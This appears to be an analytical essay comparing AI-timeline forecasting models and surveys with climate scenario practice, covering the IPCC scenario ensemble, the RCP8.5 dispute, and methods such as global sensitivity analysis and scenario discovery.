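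In the simpler model, AI automates a share f of research tasks and people do the rest. People are the bottleneck, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. With half the tasks automated, that is a factor of 2, and with 99% automated it is a factor of 100. Two equations connect this to software efficiency S, compute C and the number of human researchers L:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^a · C^z · S^(1 − β)

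f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C · S))^v)

The first equation gives the growth of software efficiency. The exponents a and z set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Since f approaches 100% but never reaches it, the model has no date at which progress becomes infinite.

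Its dates depend instead on v, about which little is known. The note assumes that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2. To take automation from 50% to 99%, effective compute has to grow about a thousandfold at the low end of that range and more than 200 million-fold at the high end. The note starts with software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, the rise from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 at the high end. Both would be shorter once automation speeds up research.

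The median date for 99% automation is 2032. In the sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time, v and β affect the result most and the other inputs have modest effects. A date after 2036 would require unfavourable values for both v and β. The note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

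METR's eight-input model is much easier to criticize than one with 33 inputs, and it has nothing like the jump from 2028 to 2049. Its agreement with the AI Futures Model is only weak confirmation, because METR built it from that model and took its inputs partly from other timelines models and partly from "asking around". There is also no good way to test it against past data, because AI did very little research before 2025.

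### What a six-week delay is worth

Policymakers can use these models to predict dates and also to compare decisions, which is the kind of conditional forecasting that Sarma and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's delay to its next model is a recent example of such a decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* by StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

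The AI Futures Project put the effect on safety far lower. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay, though he thinks this figure is slightly low.

The result assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. In most runs of the AI Futures Model, better software accounts for more than half of the progress towards human-level AI. Software keeps improving during the wait, so the postponed training run recovers most of the lost time, as with the limit on pretraining that Larsen and colleagues examined. The estimate would be much higher if progress depended mainly on starting each large training run as early as possible.

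| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*Median estimates from Lifland, if companies keep the waiting period throughout.*

By these estimates, a two-week wait achieves several times as much as a six-week training delay, because it applies to every new model and directly slows the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic has promised to experiment with the two-week wait. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would cover every small improvement to a model from January 2027.

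These comparisons may still be useful despite the model's poor record on dates. If it puts every milestone a year too late, that error affects both the run with the delay and the run without it, so much of it cancels out. An error in the most important assumption here, how much progress depends on large training runs, would not cancel out.

The estimate for the training delay leaves out the benefit of extra safety work. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if the dangerous model arrives only three days later. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

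### Comparing the forecasts with events

titotal's critique might suggest that AI forecasts in general have been too aggressive. Benjamin Todd found the opposite in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

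Cotra made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her median, but METR used harder tasks to measure it, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

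*AI 2027* itself erred in the other direction at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, on their reading of METR's estimate, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can lag a forecast on one measure and exceed it on another, so critics and supporters can each cite the measure that suits them.

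The horizon data do not yet show which curve was right. METR's 50% horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. An exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months would have reached 22 hours in those 20 months. The *AI 2027* curve with α at 10% would have reached 48 hours, before any speed-up from AI research. The measured horizon lies between the two, and an error of the size that ErnestScribbler considered could move it to either one. The current doubling time, which METR measured at 3.6 months, also lies between the 4.5 months expected on the exponential and the 2.5 months expected on the *AI 2027* curve.

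Some critics dispute the horizons themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one Naam derived for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. OpenAI had reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which come with clear instructions and checkable answers.

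If the ratio stays at 33, it delays the dates by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's current rate, without changing the curve's shape. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that benchmark horizons are growing faster than useful ability. But OpenAI's own figure had doubled from 23% in March, so AI is also improving quickly at real work.

Todd's scoring and the recent acceleration do not answer titotal's objections, because a forecaster can choose an equation for poor reasons and still get a date that is about right. Better reasoning also does not guarantee a better date. The December 2025 model corrected several real mistakes in its predecessor and forecast the superhuman coder years later, but within a year its makers thought that date was too late. Nobody will know which model came closer until the milestones arrive.

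The record of forecasts matters more than the quality of any one equation if a government only wants to know how soon to prepare. That record suggests planning for earlier dates than most experts give. But the equation matters a great deal when a government is deciding what to do. In the *AI 2027* curve, horizons grow faster because each doubling is assumed to be easier than the last. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research. Either mechanism could lead to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but only the one METR describes gives a reason to expect that restricting the use of AI in research would delay it.

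## How collections of scenarios and forecasts are read

Most officials read a summary of many model results, or hear about one famous result, rather than running a model themselves. They can then mistake the spread of model runs for a probability, or an extreme case for the expected future. A scenario that is repeated often enough may also influence what people do. Climate research has had all these problems for decades, and AI forecasting is starting to have them too.

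### What the IPCC's median is a median of

A scenario ensemble is a collection of model runs, often from many teams, gathered for comparison. The ensemble for the IPCC's sixth assessment report contains the runs that teams chose to submit. Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, describe such collections as opportunistic and unstructured, because nobody designs them to cover the possibilities evenly. Yet the IPCC, campaign groups and national climate committees often use statistics from these collections to choose strategies and set targets.

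Of the 2,266 scenarios from the open call, the IPCC could sort 1,202 by the warming they lead to. The rest failed its vetting or lacked the necessary data. The vetting mainly compared each scenario's emissions and energy figures with the recent past. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), a scenario failed if these were not "within reasonable ranges for the baseline period". A scenario could therefore pass with almost any projection for 2050. The same paper also excluded five scenarios in which solar capacity shrank, 20 in which wind capacity shrank and five with negative investment costs for solar. Correcting the starting values of the remaining scenarios removed much of the bias in their forecasts.

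All 1,202 scenarios came from thirteen models, in very unequal numbers. AIM accounts for 55, COFFEE for 65 and C-ROADS for six, so the other ten average about 108 each. AIM's team had submitted 165, but most failed the vetting.

The number of runs each team submits affects the median. Suppose one team submits 60 runs that each project removals of about 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and two other teams submit 20 runs each, with removals of 4 and 2 billion tonnes. The median across all runs is 10 billion tonnes because the first team submitted more than half of them. Counting each team's model once gives a median of 4 billion.

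Runs from the same model also share its equations and therefore its mistakes. If the errors of n estimates have an average correlation of ρ, the mean of those estimates is only as accurate as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at just 0.1, 1,202 runs are worth about ten.

Most of the runs do not estimate what will happen. In 541 of the 1,202 runs, or 45%, warming has at least a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C. Teams made so many of these runs because governments wanted to know how to meet that target, so the share does not mean that the world has a 45% chance of meeting it. Van Vuuren, quoted by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) in *Factcheck*, thinks the world is heading for 2.5–3 °C of warming.

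When a model cannot meet a strict carbon budget, its team has no pathway to submit to the database, so the most ambitious category contains only results from models whose assumptions let them meet it. Most runs that explore climate policy also use the same storyline, SSP2, in which past social and economic trends roughly continue. The range of their results therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty about population and economic growth.

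The IPCC accepts this because weighting or discarding scenarios would require its authors to judge which futures are likely or desirable, and governments expect them to stay neutral on policy. Modellers have also long refused to attach probabilities to their scenarios, so that nobody mistakes them for predictions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the newest set for climate models, described in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They give no probabilities either, because these would depend on subjective judgements that many colleagues do not share. But they require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they acknowledge that this is also a subjective judgement. A reader given a median and a range without probabilities can easily treat the number of runs as a substitute.

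### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

For the fifth IPCC report, climate modellers used four emissions scenarios called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). In the highest, RCP8.5, published in 2011, CO2 emissions triple by 2100, coal use grows fivefold, and the extra heating reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. The IPCC's best estimate of the resulting warming was 4.3 °C by the last two decades of the century.

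RCP8.5 was a baseline scenario, meaning it assumed no climate policy. Its makers placed it at roughly the 90th percentile of the baselines in the literature. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) calls it a worst case even for a world that did nothing about climate change. Many researchers nevertheless described it as "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of inaction. Hausfather and colleagues partly attribute this to poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

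The same thing had happened in the 1990s. *Scenarios* reports that researchers often used IS92a, a high-emission scenario from the IPCC's 1992 set, as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use the whole set.

Slow research cycles also kept old scenarios in use. Teams finished the successors to the RCPs between 2015 and 2017, using data that ended in 2015. When the sixth IPCC report began to appear in 2021, several of the projected years had already passed, as Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) points out. Most of the climate impact studies available for that report still used the RCPs or older scenarios.

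Critics of RCP8.5 first focused on coal, with Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioning in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters then argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off, so RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year.

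Some defenders replied that the total CO2 emitted so far still matched RCP8.5. That argument has weakened, because emissions have followed the much lower RCP4.5 more closely over the past decade. Others accepted that the scenario was unlikely but wanted to keep studying it. Some risks appear only at high levels of warming, and a warmer planet may release CO2 and methane that would add to the warming from human emissions. These are good reasons to run a high scenario, but not to call it business as usual.

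The misreading can also exaggerate the success of climate policy. The new medium scenario, which roughly follows current policies, reaches 2.8 °C in 2100.

| Assumed warming without recent progress | Warming avoided |
|---|---|
| RCP8.5, about 4.5 °C | 1.7 °C |
| Average of the baselines in the IPCC database, about 3.5 °C | 0.7 °C |

*Estimates from Hausfather and colleagues.*

Hausfather and colleagues prefer the lower figure, though they stress that nobody can know where the world was heading. Their estimate treats the average of a scenario collection as a best guess, which is doubtful. But the estimate has some outside support, since before the Paris Agreement the International Energy Agency expected 3.5 °C of warming and Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6 °C.

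### The 2026 dispute

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues described emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, as implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent emissions. The highest of their seven new scenarios reaches about 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4 °C. Even in the lowest, warming now peaks at about 1.7 °C.

On 16 May, Donald Trump posted that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC neither created nor retired RCP8.5, the high-emissions scenario at issue. Lower emissions do not prove the scenario wrong, because it described a world without climate policy and many governments have since adopted climate policies. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) called such accounts of a routine update bad faith.

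But the earlier misuse had given Trump's government a valid point. A White House order of May 2025 criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely, as Hausfather and Peters had. The government then used the misreading of one scenario to attack climate science much more broadly.

Researchers still disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since ruled it out by putting emissions on a lower path. Hausfather and colleagues think a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, though a doubling was. The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. is more critical, and his *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026) traces the case against the scenario's assumptions to a 1995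 paper on how steadily energy technology improves.

In September, Pielke (2026, *Fool Us Once*) accused Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of using the new scenarios to bring back RCP8.5. The two had called the scenarios "forecasts" in a newspaper article. Pielke was right to object to the word, which was a surprising choice for Hausfather, who had written the 2020 warning.

Part of this dispute comes from treating emissions and warming as the same thing. RCP8.5's emissions can be implausible while its level of warming remains possible, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that even the medium scenario has about a 2% chance of reaching 4 °C or more of warming by 2100. The new high scenario reaches roughly RCP8.5's level of warming by 2150.

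### Promised technologies and changing targets

Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the relationship between science and politics, argue that the IPCC helps shape the futures it assesses. When it presented pathways with large negative emissions as ways to reach 2 °C, it made an untested technology look like a normal part of climate policy. Governments also paid less attention to options the models left out. *Scenarios*, which draws on Beck and Mahony's work, notes that BECCS and similar technologies came to seem inescapable because so many pathways contained them.

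*The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), by Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, divides climate politics since the 1980s into five phases according to how governments expressed their goals. Governments first aimed to stabilise the climate, then to cut emissions by set percentages, and later set targets for atmospheric concentrations, carbon budgets and finally temperature limits. The models changed along with the goals, and so did the promised technologies, from nuclear power to carbon removal. McLaren and Markusson argue that each round of promises allowed governments to put off action, while many of the promised technologies stayed in the models.

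Both accounts are interpretive histories based on reports, scenarios and the course of the negotiations. They show convincingly that new targets, models and technologies appeared together. But they can't show what governments would have done without the models, and governments clearly also influenced the modelling. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C, and modelling teams then produced pathways for it.

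Interviews have not settled the question either. Low, Brutschin and colleagues interviewed 39 experts for *Expert perspectives on incorporating justice considerations into integrated assessment modelling*. They write that the models influence policy, industry and public debate, but they cite earlier work for this, and their interviews were mainly about how the models could take better account of justice. There is good evidence that governments and committees use the numbers, but much less about which decisions would have been different without them.

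### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

AI forecasts have an advantage over the IPCC database because forecasters usually state probabilities, so readers do not have to infer them from the number of runs. However, the stated probabilities can depend heavily on the question asked.

The clearest example is the 2023 survey that Katja Grace and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when the same would be true of every occupation.

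| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| Change in the 50% date since the 2022 survey | 13 years earlier | 48 years earlier |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. But the survey puts the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to full automation also requiring businesses to adopt the technology, but the survey told respondents to consider only feasibility for both milestones. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording, perhaps because people find it easier to imagine a machine doing a task than replacing a surgeon or a teacher.

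A government that sees only the 50% date, 2047, may conclude that it has two decades to prepare, although the same survey gave a 10% chance of reaching that milestone by 2027.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, have also moved much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions. The median date was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 by early 2026. These dates are not directly comparable with the survey's, because Metaculus needs a definition it can check and uses one that is easier to meet than many others.

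The direction of the move is more worrying than its size. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should be about as likely to move a date back as to bring it forward. If a crowd keeps moving its date the same way, it has probably been reacting too slowly, which fits Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated recent progress. Anyone who took the Metaculus crowd's 2020 median as a best estimate would have been badly misled, even though the crowd has a good record on short-term questions.

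Sarma and colleagues see the general shift towards earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they describe as independent. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Many of the people using these methods read the same papers and react to the same new models. Under the formula for correlated estimates, the average of 100 forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts. The IPCC database has a similar problem, but there anyone can at least count the runs from each model.

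### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* told one detailed story in which companies automate AI research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Its authors chose 2027 because it seemed one of the most likely single years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and other contributors had later medians, but many readers took 2027 as the authors' central forecast.

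The most likely year can easily differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives the following probabilities for the arrival of some capability:

| Before 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 14% | 10% | 49% |

The capability is at least as likely to arrive in 2027 as in any other single year, but the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 is only 27%. The median arrival year is 2029.

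Even specialists blur the difference. Sarma and colleagues write that Kokotajlo moved from around 2027 to around 2030 in late 2025, which makes the revision look larger than it was. As with RCP8.5, a routine update can then look like an admission that the scenario was wrong. The scenario's title encourages the mistake, because readers naturally take a year in a forecast's title as the prediction.

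The comparison with RCP8.5 is imperfect. RCP8.5 was near the top of the range of baselines from the start, whereas *AI 2027* described an outcome that its authors thought quite likely. Emissions also turned out well below RCP8.5. By November 2026, however, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so readers who misunderstood the title may still end up with roughly the right date.

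The US vice president, JD Vance, mentioned in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. This shows that it reached people in power, but not that any of them changed a policy because of it.

### Forecasts that feed investment

A forecast of rapid AI progress may help bring it about. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and that pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main precedent is Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular rate. The American chip industry used it as a baseline for its shared plans, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with that rate.

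The same could happen with AI. Large technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which forecasters often treat as evidence that informed people expect rapid progress. But the biggest spenders also tend to make the boldest predictions. Investors may trust the predictions because of the spending, while the companies use the predictions to justify spending more. A company may also invest without believing that AGI is near, because it would be disastrous if a competitor got there first. Its spending then looks like confidence to others, who feel they must spend more too.

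This feedback would work in the opposite direction from the one that Beck, Mahony, McLaren and Markusson describe, in which the promise of a future technology encouraged governments to delay. A forecast that powerful AI is close encourages companies to hurry, although it may also persuade governments to prepare or regulate sooner.

The evidence is thin here as well. Sarma and colleagues do not identify any AI investment that a company made because of a published forecast. Spending and optimism would also rise together if both were responses to better models. To separate these explanations, researchers would need internal records that show what executives expected before they approved a budget and where they got those expectations. Sarma and colleagues also observe that governments have tended to make too little use of forecasts and did not change policy dramatically after any single AI milestone.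 If forecasts do shape events, they probably do so more through companies and investors than through governments.

The evidence that forecasters depend on the companies they study is firmer. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. The companies also own the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research, and their staff have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. People who bet on prediction markets may own shares in AI companies, and a wealthy trader can move the price on a long-term question that few others bet on.

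A reader should be careful about counting a company's prediction, its spending, its benchmark scores and an outside forecast based on those scores as four separate pieces of evidence. Their overlap doesn't prove that the forecasts are too early, and the recent record suggests that most were too late.

### The case for one vivid scenario

A scenario can show who would have to decide what, how quickly, and with what information, while a range of dates gives an official little idea of what to do on a particular day. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The planners choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult. Writing a detailed scenario also requires making the steps fit together, and anyone can then compare its specific claims with events, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with their own scenario.

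Adding detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening. Yet readers tend to find it more convincing with every step, because each one explains the next. People can also use a frightening scenario to defend almost any precaution, and Sarma and colleagues warn that too much caution does harm that is hard to see, such as preventing useful research.

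How much a scenario's probability matters depends on the cost of preparing for it. Suppose a measure would prevent $25 billion of damage if the scenario came true. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worth taking at any probability above 4%, so whether the probability is 10% or 40% makes little difference. If it costs $5 billion, the threshold rises to 20%, and a planner who mistakes a possible scenario for the expected one may spend the money badly.

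## Modelling practices that expose uncertainty

A planner who prepares for a scenario needs to know which of its assumptions matter most and what happens if they are wrong. Climate researchers have developed several ways to find out, and AI forecasters have begun to use some of them.

*A Review of Criticisms of Integrated Assessment Models and Proposed Approaches* (Gambhir, Butnar and colleagues, 2019) considers whether to scrap IAMs, transform them, or supplement them with other methods, using BECCS as a test case. Without IAMs, estimates of the role of BECCS would depend on experts' intuition, which is harder to inspect than an equation, and nobody could calculate the cost of a smaller supply of plant material. Modellers are already transforming IAMs by adding detail, but every extra region, crop and type of power plant adds assumptions for outsiders to check. Gambhir and colleagues therefore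 prefer to supplement the models with land-use studies, expert workshops and research on physical limits. The United Kingdom's Committee on Climate Change already does something similar. It has used global IAMs to find emissions levels consistent with 2 °C, a national energy model to plan the country's share, and a detailed electricity model to check whether the plan could work.

The IPCC's mitigation group funded an assessment that contributed to the review, so the review isn't entirely independent. But other researchers share its doubts about adding detail. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that the United States government used to assess a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. Yet one key number, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor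 of 1,000, and the other detail could not make up for that. METR's cut from 33 parameters to eight in its AI timelines model follows the same reasoning.

### Publishing assumptions and results

Outsiders can use the IPCC's public scenario databases to check what the models rely on. *From Zero to Hero?* (Fuhrman, McJeon and colleagues, 2019) examined 90 runs that end the century at 1.5 °C of warming and found that BECCS and new forests provided almost all the carbon removal. The IPCC also released the code behind many of the headline statements and figures in its 2018 report on 1.5 °C, according to *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues, 2022).

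Publishing a model's inputs can let readers find mistakes that its results don't show. One multi-model study listed a cost of $3,500 per kilowatt for large solar plants in 2020, based on an analysis from 2008. Because the number was in the supplementary material, Gambhir and colleagues could point out that typical costs were already closer to $1,000.

But the databases contain far more results than inputs. Guivarch and colleagues want modellers to add, in a common format, their assumptions and an explanation of how they designed each set of runs. Pirani, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2024) report in *Scenarios in IPCC assessments* that screening the submissions for the sixth report was slow and that authors had to recalculate figures several times between late drafts. They propose a "live" database that researchers would maintain between reports. Even so, Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge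 that most IAMs are too complex for a peer reviewer to test fully.

AI timeline models are much smaller than IAMs. titotal could work out the *AI 2027* curve from about 300 lines of public code, and anyone can change the inputs of GATE and the AI Futures Model in interactive online versions. In this respect, AI forecasters are ahead of many IAM teams. But they have no shared database where readers can compare forecasts of the same milestone, and Sarma and colleagues find that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models.

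Open code also doesn't give outsiders access to private data. AI companies hold the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could share such data with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium.

### Changing all the inputs together

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its assumptions change. The easiest method is to change one input at a time, but this misses effects that appear only when several inputs change together.

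Suppose the time until a capability arrives equals the number of doublings still needed times the length of each doubling. Two doublings of 3.6 months each take 7.2 months. Needing four doublings instead of two adds 7.2 months, and a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 adds 6.8. Both changes together add 20.8 months, not the 14 an analyst might expect after testing them separately.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs at once over many runs. It can then calculate how much of the variation in the result Y comes from one input X:

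S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average of Y for a given value of X while the other inputs vary. An S of 0.6 means that X alone accounts for 60% of the variance. If the inputs are independent and their S values add up to much less than 1, the rest of the variance comes from inputs acting together.

Such analyses often show that results are less certain than their makers suggested. Saltelli and colleagues cite one on the future area of irrigated farmland, in which estimates varied more than fivefold once it combined uncertainty about population, the spread of irrigation and the relationship between them. They also cite a 2020 forecast of 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom if the government did nothing. The modellers' own test gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000, but it varied only one parameter.

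In runs of the WITCH integrated assessment model (IAM), the discount rate interacted strongly with the available carbon removal technologies. Yet Gambhir and colleagues wrote in 2019 that IAM studies did not usually examine in depth what drives their results. They warned that the main modelling teams could drift into "group-think" about which inputs are reasonable.

AI forecasters have partly adopted practices that expose uncertainty. The *AI 2027* simulation varied most of its inputs together, METR's simpler model includes a test that changes one input at a time, and Epoch AI has promised a full analysis of GATE.

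S depends on the ranges that the analyst chooses, and an input that never varies has an S of zero. The original *AI 2027* runs kept α fixed, so a global analysis of them would have made α appear irrelevant, although it is one of the model's most important assumptions.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Governments often need to know the conditions under which a plan would fail, which a ranking of inputs doesn't identify. In scenario discovery, an analyst runs a plan under many combinations of assumptions, marks each run as a success or a failure, and uses an algorithm to search for a simple description of the failures. One such algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the runs and at each step removes those in a thin slice of one input's range, so that failures make up a growing share of the runs that remain. It might find that a climate plan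 usually fails if carbon removal stays below 3 billion tonnes a year and energy demand grows by more than 1% a year.

Suppose the plan fails in 300 of 1,000 runs. If 250 runs fit the description and 210 of them are failures, the description captures 70% of all failures and is right 84% of the time. Loosening it would capture more failures but also include more successes.

Guivarch and colleagues report that climate researchers have used scenario discovery to find which assumptions push warming past a threshold, though such studies are still fairly rare. The method works best when one team has designed its runs to cover combinations of assumptions systematically. In a collection of submitted runs like the IPCC's, a missing combination may only mean that nobody tried it. *From optimal to robust climate strategies* (Ferrari, Carlino and colleagues, 2022) applies similar thinking to cost-benefit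 models, which normally produce the best pathway for a single set of assumptions.

Large IAMs take too long to run thousands of times, so some researchers build emulators, which are simple equations that imitate a model's results. Xiong, Tanaka and colleagues (2022), in *emIAM v1.0*, did this for ten IAMs. They ran one of them, GET, with 22 carbon price paths and eight sets of available technologies, 176 runs in all, and used existing results for the others. They then fitted a curve to each set of results:

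p(x) = a · x^b + c · x^d

Here x is the percentage cut in emissions and p is the carbon price needed to achieve it. Combined with a simple climate model, the curves reproduced most of the original emission pathways adequately. But the curves assume that a given percentage cut needs the same carbon price in any year, and that cutting one gas does not affect emissions of another.

An emulator also reproduces the original model's mistakes, and can add its own when used outside the range of its data. Tanaka, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating an Integrated Assessment Model to Project Long-Term Emissions*, extended results from the REMIND model to 2300, although the ten runs they used stop at 2100. They justify this by noting that most of the curves stayed about the same between 2050 and 2100, which is weak evidence about the next two centuries.

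AI timeline models run quickly enough that they don't need emulators. But forecasters mostly use the runs to produce a spread of dates, and rarely to find the conditions under which a particular safety plan would come too late. Lifland's estimates of what a training delay would achieve come closer to doing this.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a simpler method to build AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether a reliable alignment method exists. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten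 storylines. They revised the storylines with help from 20 outside experts and deliberately gave no probabilities.

This method makes it easy to notice futures that a single storyline would leave out, but the results depend heavily on which combinations the staff discard. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. The staff ruled out the combination of an all-out AI race between the United States and China and no automated AI research, because they found it unrealistic. They also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, cause no large-scale misuse. They did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is reasonable for planning, and they explain it openly, but a reader who judged the danger by counting storylines would overestimate it.

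Yes-or-no questions also depend on definitions that can go out of date. The think tank counts an open-weight model as powerful if its training took more than 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so an open-weight model could be as capable as them and still count as a "no".

### Removing the contested technology

The most direct way to find out how much a plan depends on a technology is to remove the technology from the model, which modellers can do at two points. If they remove BECCS at the start, the model cuts emissions earlier, and the result shows how much more it costs to do without BECCS. If they remove it partway through a pathway that relies on it, the early decades of high emissions have already happened, and the result shows the possible consequences of that reliance.

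Fuhrman and colleagues cite a two-model study in which assuming that direct air capture would be available lowered carbon prices in 2030 by up to 50%. The study also found that warming could overshoot by 0.8 °C in 2100 if the world relied on the technology and it grew more slowly than projected. A policymaker who saw only the lower carbon price would miss this risk.

Sometimes a model finds no solution without the technology. Gambhir and colleagues caution that this can happen because the model has too few alternatives, limits how fast they can grow, or needs extremely high prices, none of which proves that the goal is impossible in the real world. Finding a solution doesn't prove that the goal is achievable, either. Some pathways in the fifth IPCC report count as solutions although their carbon prices reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

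The AI plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include no comparable test for automated alignment research. Developers could begin with rough arithmetic. In the earlier example of a four-year safety project, with AI making most work four times as fast, the project finished nine months too late. If AI sped up capabilities work but did not help safety research, the project would finish three years too late. A developer that relies on automated alignment research should therefore say whether it is willing to wait more than two years longer if that research fails.

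### Separate targets for cuts and removals

A net zero target does not specify how much of the reduction must come from cutting emissions and how much can come from removing CO2. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year can reach net zero by cutting 90 million tonnes and removing 10 million, or by cutting 40 million and removing 60 million. If half the planned removal fails, its net emissions are 5 million tonnes a year under the first plan and 30 million under the second.

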